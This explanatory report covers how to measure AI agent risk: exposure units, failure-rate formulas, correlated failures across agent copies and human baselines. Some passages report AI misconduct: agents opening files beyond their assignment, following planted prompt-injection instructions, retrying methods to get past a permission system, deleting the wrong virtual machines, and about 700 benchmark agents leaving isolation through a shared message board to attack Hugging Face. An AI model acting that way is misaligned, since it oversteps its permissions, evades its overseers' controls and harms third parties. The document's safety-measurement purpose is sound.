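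Tasks avoid these problems of speed. For this reason, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used tasks as the unit in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, which adapts the cohort study, a medical research method that follows a defined group of people over time. They gave each of 200 agents the same 18 tasks in a test environment and recorded how often an agent went beyond its assignment, for instance by opening files outside its task folder. This behaviour, which they call probing, occurred in 18 per cent of the 3,600 tasks, and 36 per cent of the agents did it at least once.

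The probing rate stayed between 17 and 19 per cent from the early tasks to the later ones, so twice as many tasks meant about twice as many incidents, as the insurers' first test requires. Agents also opened unnecessary files inside their folder, in 32 per cent of the first six tasks but only 19 per cent of the remaining twelve. This behaviour failed the test because its rate would depend on how many tasks each agent had already done.

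Jiang and Colditz could standardise their tasks, but real tasks vary widely in size. Changing the colour of a button counts as one task, and so does moving a company's database to a new server. A developer could also split one job into ten tasks to lower the rate per task, although customers' orders and support tickets would provide a check on the count.

To correct for task size, a developer could count each task as the number of hours a skilled person would need for it, as METR does in its time horizons. But someone would have to estimate those hours for every task, and overestimates would lower the event rate. Effort is also an unreliable guide to danger, since a person can delete a database in seconds but may need a week to document it.

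User-years and organisation-years are easy to count, and insurers of professionals already use similar units, often charging per physician-year or per lawyer. But these units don't show how much an agent does. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so one user-year covers about 1,000 hours. A company that expands from one agent to 500 still adds only one organisation-year each year. Bouska describes a similar difficulty with insurance for company directors, where having twice as many directors probably doesn't double a company's risk. She suggests that insurers may be reluctant to offer this cover because they have no meaningful unit for it.

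### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers use different units for different kinds of safety equipment. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes systems that act only when something goes wrong from those that are in control all the time. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reproduces the standards body's examples. Emergency protection in a chemical plant and anti-lock brakes act on demand, while burner controls and an aircraft's electronic flight controls operate continuously.

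Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why engineers measure the reliability of emergency systems and continuous controls differently. An emergency system can be broken for months without hurting anyone, because the fault becomes dangerous only when the plant needs the system, so engineers measure the probability that it fails on demand. The failure of a continuous control can cause an accident directly, so they measure failures per hour.

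The standard draws the line between low and high demand at one demand per year. According to a white paper from NTNU, a Norwegian university, and SINTEF, a research institute, the related standard for process plants permits either measure for high-demand systems. Multiplying failures per demand by the rate of demand gives failures over time. For example, if a plant needs its emergency system once every ten years and the system fails one time in 100, the plant can expect one unprotected emergency every 1,000 years.

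Agents also face hazards from outside, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent may read. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured this hazard both per run and per demand. One model, Qwen3.5 122B, followed the planted instruction in 10 per cent of all test runs. But the instruction reached the model in only 44 per cent of runs, and the model followed it in 22 per cent of those. The 22 per cent figure is the failure rate per demand. If one real task in 1,000 exposed the agent to such an instruction, and the attacks resembled those in the tests, about 22 tasks in 100,000 would go wrong.

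A rate per demand misses harm that happens without a trigger. The same tests planted cues that might lead an agent to write to an app outside its assignment. Qwen3.5 122B wrote to such an app in 9 per cent of the runs in which it read the cue and in 6 per cent of all runs. It read the cue in only 35 per cent of runs, so about half of these violations happened in runs where it had not read the cue.

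An agent that watches a server overnight works more like a continuous control. It can do harm by failing to act, which leaves no tool call to count, so hours are the better unit of exposure.

Airlines publish accident rates per flight hour and per departure. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recorded 29 airline accidents in 2010, or 0.163 per 100,000 flight hours and 0.301 per 100,000 departures. Its preliminary count for 2011 was 31. The rate per hour rose by 7 per cent but the rate per departure rose by 14 per cent, because airlines flew almost the same number of hours with fewer departures.

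Aviation safety researchers usually prefer to measure risk per departure because the risk is highest during take-off and landing. A ten-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, just like a one-hour flight, so a rate per hour makes long-haul airlines look safer by counting nine more hours of relatively safe cruising. The ratio of miles to departures also changes over time. Cook, in *NTSB*, quotes the agency's finding that the average trip by US airlines became about 214 miles longer between 2001 and 2017.

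Many coding sessions consist of hours of reading and testing around a few steps that affect other people. If agents do more reading and testing before each of those steps, their event rate per tool call will fall even if the steps are just as dangerous.

### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Two invented agents show how much can depend on the unit.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 2 | 1 |
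| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool calls per session | 100 | 20 |
| Total tool calls | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Events per 10,000 sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Events per million tool calls | 2 | 5 |

Agent B is safer per session, but Agent A is safer per call. The ranking reverses because A has twice as many events as B but makes five times as many calls. Counts as small as 1 and 2 could easily differ by chance, but the same reversal would occur with 100 and 200 events in a million sessions each.

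The better choice depends on what the agents accomplish in a session, which session and call counts don't measure. If each repairs one bug of the same kind, B is better for the customer, because A makes 80 more calls and causes twice as much harm for the same result. If A repairs five bugs per session and B repairs one, A is better, because it causes 2 events per 50,000 repairs and B causes 5.

The choice of unit can make either agent look safer, so the developer should set the unit and the rules for counting events before seeing the results.

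### Counting consequential actions by type and permission

For most agents that change things, the best main unit of exposure is the consequential action, a tool call whose effect is hard to reverse or reaches people or systems outside the workspace. Suppose the illustrative service has grown from 100,000 to 200,000 tasks a month and averages 50 tool calls per task. Its agents then make 10 million calls a month. If 1 per cent of these are consequential, a little above Anthropic's figure for irreversible calls, the agents take 100,000 consequential actions a month, or one for every two tasks.

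If the service still causes 10 realised losses per 100,000 tasks, it now has 20 losses a month. That is 2 losses per million tool calls or, if every loss results from a consequential action, 20 per 100,000 consequential actions.

Consequential actions can serve as the unit of exposure for agents, as take-offs and landings do for aircraft. An agent that reads 30 more files before changing a database makes 30 more tool calls but still takes one consequential action, so extra caution or wordiness does not increase the denominator of the rate. People take many of the same actions, and a database can log a deletion whether an engineer or an agent ordered it, so their rates can be compared. To work out the risk of a whole run, the developer still has to combine the risks of all its actions.

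*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) also treats the action as the basic unit of risk. It scores each action in its context from 0 to 100. In its sample settings, an agent may go ahead with an action that scores below 30 but must refer one above 60 to a person. A language model produces many of the scores, so they reflect how risky an action looks. A service using *AURA* would still need records of its losses to find out how often each kind of action goes wrong.

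A message and a database deletion do not carry the same risk, so the service should calculate a separate rate for each type of action. It should also separate them by permission, because an agent that needs an engineer's approval to delete a table presents a different risk from one that can delete it alone. These groups do the same job as the driver's age and district in car insurance. The figures for the illustrative service might look like this:

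| Type of action and permission | Actions a month | Realised losses | Losses per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to customers, without approval | 60,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Changes to live software, with approval | 28,000 | 7 | 25 |
| Changes to live databases, without approval | 10,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Deletions from live databases, without approval | 2,000 | 4 | 200 |
| All consequential actions | 100,000 | 20 | 20 |

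The average of 20 hides a fortyfold difference in loss rates between messages and deletions. It is also easy to manipulate. If the service sent another 100,000 routine messages a month, with the same loss rate as its existing ones, total losses would rise from 20 to 25, but the overall rate would fall from 20 to 12.5 per 100,000 actions, even though the rates for the four groups stayed the same. Waymo's overall percentage would improve in the same way if Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco.

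There is some evidence that harm rates depend more on the situation than on the choice of model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates agent incidents in test environments. Differences between the recreated situations explain 75 per cent of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2 per cent.

Supervision also varies with the work. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A developer that doesn't group actions by permission might mistake the effect of closer supervision for a difference between types of action.

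The number of groups has to stay small because even the riskiest one has only 4 losses a month. It makes sense to separate only the types and permissions that are likely to have very different loss rates.

### Harm that the count can miss

Deciding which actions are consequential takes judgement. In its study, Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, more than deploying fixes to live web applications, at 3.6. Displaying a record doesn't change the database, but nobody can undo a disclosure to the wrong person. A rule that counted only changes and deletions would therefore leave out some consequential actions.

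The name of a tool may not help either. About two thirds of the calls in Pinto's study were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can list the files in a folder or erase them all. It can also start a script that deletes 1,000 customer records. The developer would record one action if it counts calls and 1,000 if it counts deletions. When counting calls, an agent that deleted the records one by one would do the same damage with a denominator 1,000 times as large.

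A developer can limit this problem by classifying actions by the permission they use and what they change, using the receiving system's records. For example, the developer could count a batch of deletions as one action, whether the agent makes it in one call or many, and record the batch's size separately. The rule will still be arbitrary in places, but if it stays the same for every version of the agent, a change in the rate cannot come from a change in the definition.

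Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might copy a password into a log file while testing a program, then an hour later upload the log folder to a public website so that a customer can see the test results. Copying the password changed nothing outside the workspace, and uploading test results looks routine. The service can assign the loss to the upload, where the password first got out, but the rate for uploads is then a poor measure of the earlier mistake. Anthropic could not study such sequences in its API data because it saw each call in isolation.

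Some losses occur without any consequential action by the agent. In Pinto's study, the agent wrote database queries that an engineer then ran on the live system. Those queries could only read data, but if a similar arrangement allowed changes, a harmful change would appear in the logs as the engineer's action. Santoro's unit, the AI-assisted decision, would include such a case. A rate per task would also include it, because a task covers everything the agent did, recommended or failed to do.

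The illustrative service should therefore count every loss, even those it cannot trace to a consequential action, and publish a rate per task alongside the rates for each group. If losses per task rise while the group rates stay level, the agents may be taking more consequential actions per task, or riskier ones, which the action counts will show. If those counts have not changed, the added harm is probably coming from something the classification leaves out.

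## How risk accumulates over long runs and many copies

A loss rate per consequential action gives the risk of a single step. A customer who lets an agent work on a database overnight needs to know the risk of the whole run, and the company operating the agent needs to know how bad a month of many such runs could be.

### From one action to a whole run

Suppose each action has a probability p of causing a loss, and the outcome of one action has no effect on the others. The chance that one action causes no loss is 1 − p, and the chance that n actions all cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one loss is therefore:

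1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a loss per action, p, is 1 in 100,000 and the agent takes n = 500 consequential actions, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.5 per cent, or one run in 200. Multiplying p by n gives almost the same answer as long as the product is small. For 100,000 actions, multiplying would give 100 per cent, but the true chance is 63 per cent, because some runs would have several losses and others none.

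The illustrative service averages 20 losses per 100,000 consequential actions, so a run of 500 such actions at that rate would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one loss.

If a run mixes several types of action, the service has to multiply the chances that each type causes no loss to get the chance that the whole run causes none. For example, moving a customer's data might take 300 changes to a live database, at 60 losses per 100,000 changes, and 10 deletions, at 200 losses per 100,000 deletions. The chance of at least one loss is 18 per cent, nearly twice the chance for the 500 average actions.

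By the same formula, to keep the chance of a loss in 500 actions below 1 per cent, the service would need at most 2 losses per 100,000 actions, a tenth of its present average.

### The half-life of an agent

These calculations assume that an agent is as likely to cause a loss on its last action as on its first. In engineering terms, the hazard rate (the chance of failure in the next moment, given that none has happened yet) is constant. The chance of getting through without a failure then halves over each successive period of a fixed length, called the half-life, as in radioactive decay.

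Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons. Under a constant hazard, a model's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, is also its half-life. A model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggests that this is because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which have to succeed.

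For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of T, a constant hazard gives this chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32T, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. METR publishes both. The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted value given the noise in the results.

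Later models are further from the prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which quotes a METR statement. METR's 50 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

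| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 | At least 5 h 9 min |

The 50 per cent horizons are imprecise. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original suite, which METR used for this estimate, had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the current suite has 31. But even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.5, 27 minutes would be only a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. For Mythos Preview, a true 50 per cent horizon above 16 hours would make the ratio even smaller.

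### What mixed difficulty does to the curve

One explanation for the low ratios is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and withdrew his suggestion of a constant hazard.

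Mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce the same curve, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but the combined success rate falls to 80 per cent at 21 minutes and to 50 per cent at just under 2 hours, a ratio of 0.18. The rate drops quickly at first because the agent fails more of the hard tasks as they get longer. It then drops slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

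In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that the type of curve METR fits can always come from a mixture of tasks with different constant hazard rates if the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. The low ratios for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview rule out a single hazard rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant hazard rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides good evidence that tasks of similar length vary in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3 per cent of tasks.

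Repeated runs can help distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from a mix of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard is constant, two independent attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. Zhao found that for the five leading models in METR's first data release, pairs of runs both succeeded more often than single runs on tasks twice as long. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

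Zhao's result is tentative. It could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time they take people. In METR's larger second release, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Some other shared influence, such as a faulty server, would also make runs succeed or fail together more often. Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce this problem but could not rule it out.

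The choice of curve matters most at very high success rates. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours, a constant hazard implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 implies about 16 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, partly because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

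All these figures describe task failures, which may be harmless, so they cannot be converted into a rate of harm. In the survival curves, failure also ends the task, whereas an agent can cause a loss, carry on and cause another. Because METR measures task length in human working time, a horizon doesn't show how many consequential actions the agent took.

### How one action affects the next

Actions within a run are rarely independent, because an agent builds on its earlier work. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, every later change may be harmful. Suppose agents do 10,000 runs of 500 consequential actions each, with an average of 1 loss per 100,000 actions, or 50 losses in total. If the actions were independent, nearly all 50 losses would occur in separate runs, so about 0.5 per cent of runs would have a loss. If all 50 occurred in one run because the agent had confused the two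 databases, the average would be the same, but only 0.01 per cent of runs would have a loss, and one customer would suffer all 50.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) takes a faster-than-linear decline in reliability on longer tasks as evidence that errors at different steps are positively correlated. It concludes that this correlation makes failure of the whole task exponentially more likely. That can be true only if early mistakes cause additional errors. If the average error rate per step stays the same, concentrating the errors in fewer runs leaves more runs with no errors.

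Retries can add to the risk. Suppose a permission system stops 99 per cent of attempts to delete protected files. An agent that tries once has a 1 per cent chance of deleting them. If it tries 20 different methods, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 18 per cent. Repeating an identical command might add nothing, because the system would probably refuse it every time. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries as a failure of an agent's control loop.

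An agent that notices a mistake may be able to correct it, which reduces the risk. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, but it was above 20 per cent. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but he notes that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern. A good record of recovery on tasks is weak evidence about the risk of irreversible harm. An agent that often fixes faulty code before anyone uses it still cannot take back a medical record that it has sent to the wrong person.

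### Why copies fail together

Separate runs are not fully independent. Agents in different customers' accounts may use the same model, instructions and tools, and one update can change all of them at once. METR's original curve-fitting method treats every run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, noting that an agent's results on related tasks tend to be similar. Their own model allows repeated runs of one task to be correlated.

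*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In 18,000 test missions, scored by fixed rules, one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one did. Replacing the second copy with a different model reduced the association between the two agents' failures, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it further.

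Overlapping failures matter for a service that uses one agent to check another's work. Suppose each agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 per cent. With a 90 per cent overlap, both would fail on about 9.5 per cent, so the second agent would provide hardly any protection. The experiment, reported in a preprint by independent researchers, probably overstates the problem for copies doing unrelated work, because both agents worked on the same mission and some missions may be difficult for any model.

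The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but it acknowledges that there is little evidence of this from deployed systems. Agents that use one another's output face another risk. Rabanser and colleagues explain that one agent's false statement can become a premise that the others accept.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. For example, a single flood can stop two reliable emergency pumps in the same basement. One standard method uses a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate. Suppose each pump fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.01 per cent of those times. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, both fail about 0.11 per cent of those times, or eleven times as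 often.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to three agents that answer the same question and vote on the result. The vote can correct a mistake made by one agent but not one made by all three, and agents with different base models may still share instructions, sources and training data. Adding agents also doesn't prevent a failure in the program that counts the votes.

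A fleet of driverless cars can also have a common-cause failure, such as a software update that makes every car misjudge the path of a towed trailer. The miles the cars drove before the update would not have revealed this fault. But the cars would meet trailers at different times, so the operator might be able to withdraw the update after the first crash. By contrast, if a thousand agents start the same maintenance job at midnight, all of them could make the same mistake before anyone notices.

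### Two services with the same average

An average loss rate does not show how likely a very large loss is. Suppose two services each carry out 100,000 consequential actions a month. Service A averages 20 independent losses a month. Service B averages 10 independent losses a month, but it also has a 1 per cent chance each month of a shared fault that causes 1,000 more, so its overall average is also 20.

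| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in a typical month | 20 | 10 |
| Average monthly losses over the long run | 20 | 20 |
| Long-run losses per 100,000 actions | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of at least 1,000 losses in one month during a year | Practically zero | 11% |

Service B has an 89 per cent chance of getting through its first year without the shared fault. If it did, its record would show about 10 losses per 100,000 actions, half its true average, and it would look twice as safe as Service A.

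Even a slight correlation can make the monthly total much less predictable. If n actions each have a loss probability of p, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of losses is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the illustrative service, n is 100,000 and p is 0.0002. If its losses were independent, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 losses a month, so most months would have between 15 and 25. A correlation of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation to about 45. With that correlation, if one action causes a loss, the chance that any other action that month also causes one rises from 20 to about 120 in 100,000. The average would still be 20 losses a month, but many months would have fewer and a few would have far more.

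### Seven hundred agents in one attack

An incident in July 2026 shows how strongly agents running at the same time can influence one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

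Of the 1,200 agents, 58 per cent joined. If the agents had been independent, the 95 per cent interval would be 56 to 61 per cent. That is far too narrow, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects. Many also had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. One internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026). The incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200 as evidence of how often such an attack happens, because if OpenAI repeated the evaluation, perhaps no agents would find the message board, or perhaps thousands would.

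The 1,200 also include only agents that used the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, for example, 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for other agents, particularly those doing ordinary work.

A developer recording an incident that involves many agents should count one harmful event and note separately how many agents took part and how much damage they did. If 700 agents took part, counting 700 events would suggest 700 separate failures, but leaving out the number of agents would hide the incident's scale. The developer should also record which runs shared a model version, instructions, an update or a means of communication. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a million harmless runs came from many different conditions or from a single configuration that has not yet met the situation in which it fails.

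## Finding a human baseline

Whether 20 losses per 100,000 consequential actions is acceptable for an agent depends partly on how many losses people cause when they take the same actions. The human baseline is the event rate of people doing comparable work under comparable conditions. Waymo can build a baseline for driving from police reports and mileage estimates. A company whose agents repair software or administer databases has to decide which people to compare the agents with, then find or create records of what those people do.

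### Which people to compare with

There are at least four plausible comparators, and the same agent can look safe against one and dangerous against another.

| Comparator | What the comparison tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The average worker | Whether harm would fall if agents replaced the present workforce | The average includes tired, careless and badly trained people |
| The competent and careful worker | Whether the agent meets a professional standard | Someone has to define careful work and find it in the records |
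| The best available process, with review | Whether the agent is safer than people who check each other's work | The quality of review varies widely |
| A person working with AI tools | Whether handing the whole job to an agent adds to the harm | The tools change every few months |

Suppose engineers working alone would cause 8 severe events per 100,000 actions, and a colleague's review stops half of them. An unreviewed agent that causes 6 is safer than an engineer working alone but more dangerous than an engineer whose work is reviewed as usual.

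A baseline that includes review should reflect the review people actually do. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can check before merging them into the main code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

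People who work without AI are becoming hard to find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70 per cent of developers reported using AI daily. In the company the paper studied, 113 developers had never used either of the two main AI tools, according to usage logs, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Records from before AI use became common avoid this problem, but they describe older software and working practices.

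The most useful baseline for a release decision is whatever the customer would use instead of the agent. In software development, that is increasingly an engineer who uses AI tools and whose work goes through the company's usual review.

### The dispute over drunk drivers

People who set benchmarks for automated vehicles have disagreed over the same choice. National crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) points out that a vehicle that crashes at the average rate is statistically "somewhere between drunk and sober".

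Goodall calculated the crash rate of a "model driver", who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He used a US study that had recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. Analysts had examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Drivers met the model standard in 18.7 per cent of ordinary driving but only 12.3 per cent of crashes, so driving in general was about 1.5 times as risky as model driving. The average rate was 20.2 crashes per million miles, including minor bumps, which gives a rate of 13.5 for the model driver.

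Nearly all of this reduction comes from attention and caution. Excluding only drunk driving lowers the rate from 20.2 to 20.1. Koopman (2024), however, links driving under the influence to 28 per cent of road deaths and distraction to 9 per cent. Leaving out drunk drivers would therefore barely change a benchmark for all crashes but could greatly change one for deaths.

There is a good argument for including drunk drivers in the human baseline, since they are on the road and a robotaxi that takes one of them home prevents real harm. The argument against is that society already forbids drunk driving, so a machine should not earn approval by being slightly better than a mixture of legal and illegal behaviour. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat the exclusion as a policy decision. Comparing a machine with the average driver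 helps assess total harm, while comparing it with a sober driver holds it to a standard of conduct. An average for database work would similarly include engineers who skip backups to finish early.

People who agree that the baseline should be a careful driver may still disagree about what careful driving is. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Waymo also compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Koopman wants the comparison to include judgement. After a crash near a chaotic school drop-off in Santa Monica, he asked whether the car had been driving cautiously enough for its surroundings, however fast it reacted. An AI agent could likewise read every line of a program correctly and still be careless, for example by installing a risky change during a shop's busiest hour.

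UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which collisions a person could have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the human driver had avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases, while the other generally braked much earlier and seemed overly careful.

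The test favoured the human drivers, because the researchers chose events that had not ended in a crash and left out distracted drivers. But a model of a careful driver should avoid collisions that ordinary attentive people avoided. If regulators struggle to specify careful braking, careful database administration is likely to be even harder to specify in general terms.

### Judging an agent as a professional

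In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen propose that courts compare an automated vehicle's behaviour in each loss it causes with what an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done. Courts would not have to describe the careful driver in advance. The manufacturer would not be liable for the vehicle's driving unless the vehicle reduced the risk less than that driver would have. In that case it would be liable even if the fleet as a whole crashed less often than people do.

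The idea comes from negligence law. In 1856 an English court defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which quotes the case, objects that carelessness and inattention are states of mind that only people have. The proposed standard can largely avoid this difficulty because it depends on what the vehicle did. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues for applying that standard to AI systems generally, since it already governs the human behaviour they imitate.

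Courts sometimes expect more or less than reasonable care. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, lists customary care and utmost care among the alternatives. For an engineer deleting a database table, customary care might mean confirming which database is open, making a backup and getting a colleague's approval. Utmost care might also mean restoring the backup on another machine to prove it works. An agent can follow the same steps, and reviewers could often check its logs to see whether it did.

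GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines would be easy to judge against a human baseline, because a reasonable engineer who could not find the right ones would have stopped and asked.

Other cases would be harder because agents and people have different strengths. An engineer who makes an urgent repair without first reading a 400-page manual may have acted reasonably, but an agent might be able to read the manual in a minute. But the agent may not know about a warning that everyone in the office heard over lunch. A professional standard for agents would have to specify whether to judge an agent by what a person could have known or by what the agent could have known.

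A case-by-case standard is useful after a loss, but it cannot by itself support a release decision because it does not show how often losses will happen. The service could count only the losses where its agents fell below the standard, but it would then have to judge every human loss in the same way. People could dispute many of those judgements, as they do with fault in car crashes. It is better to count all losses for the main comparison and judge each serious one separately.

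In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) instead proposes a negligence standard based on rates. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI combined, who do the same kind of work. Suppose people cause 4 severe events per 100,000 actions and existing agents cause 2. If people take 90 per cent of the actions, the combined rate is 3.8, and a new agent with a rate of 3 meets the standard. If agents take 90 per cent, the combined rate drops to 2.2, and the same agent is negligent. The standard therefore adjusts as agents take on more of the work, but applying it requires event counts and exposure for the whole field, which nobody has for agents.

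### What existing records of human error count

Engineers have measured human error for decades, mostly in industries where it can kill people. Other organisations keep records of failed software changes, lost data and wrong payments. Few of these records measure the same thing as a loss rate for agents.

| Record | What it counts | Unit | Use as a baseline for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP and HEART | Errors, harmful or not | Opportunity for error, or task | The unit fits, but the outcome does not |
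| Change-failure rate | Software releases that need urgent repair | Release | Close for software changes, but severity varies |
| Revert rate | Changes that undo earlier changes | Pull request | Weak, because many harmful changes are never reverted |
| Data-breach reports | Reported losses and disclosures | Usually none | Gives a count but no rate |
| Payment audits | Money paid wrongly | Money paid | Useful for payments if the auditor can isolate workers' mistakes |

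THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, comes from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for the US nuclear regulator. THERP defines the human error probability as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that someone notices the error.

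THERP allows for a second person's check being influenced by the first person's work. Suppose an engineer picks the wrong database 1 per cent of the time, and a colleague checking the choice independently would miss an error 1 per cent of the time. Both would then fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the colleague is moderately influenced by the engineer, THERP raises the colleague's chance of missing the error to (1 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 7, or about 15 per cent. Both then fail about 15 times in 10,000. Multiplying the two people's separate error rates can therefore underestimate the baseline error rate for reviewed work.

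HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quicker method that Williams developed in the 1980s. It starts with a probability for a general type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = starting probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

The proportion is the analyst's judgement of how strongly the condition applies. Restoring a system to an earlier state by following a procedure, with some checking, has a starting error probability of 0.003. Shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that the shortage applies at 40 per cent of its full strength, the probability becomes 0.003 × ((11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1), or 0.015.

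An opportunity for error is similar to a consequential action, so the unit transfers fairly well. But even the starting probability means 300 errors per 100,000 opportunities, and most of these errors may do no harm. If the true rate were 4 severe events per 100,000 opportunities, only about one error in 75 would lead to a severe event. That share depends on each company's backups, permissions and reviews. The published probabilities also rely heavily on expert judgement and industrial work, so they are better for finding error-prone steps than for setting an agent's benchmark.

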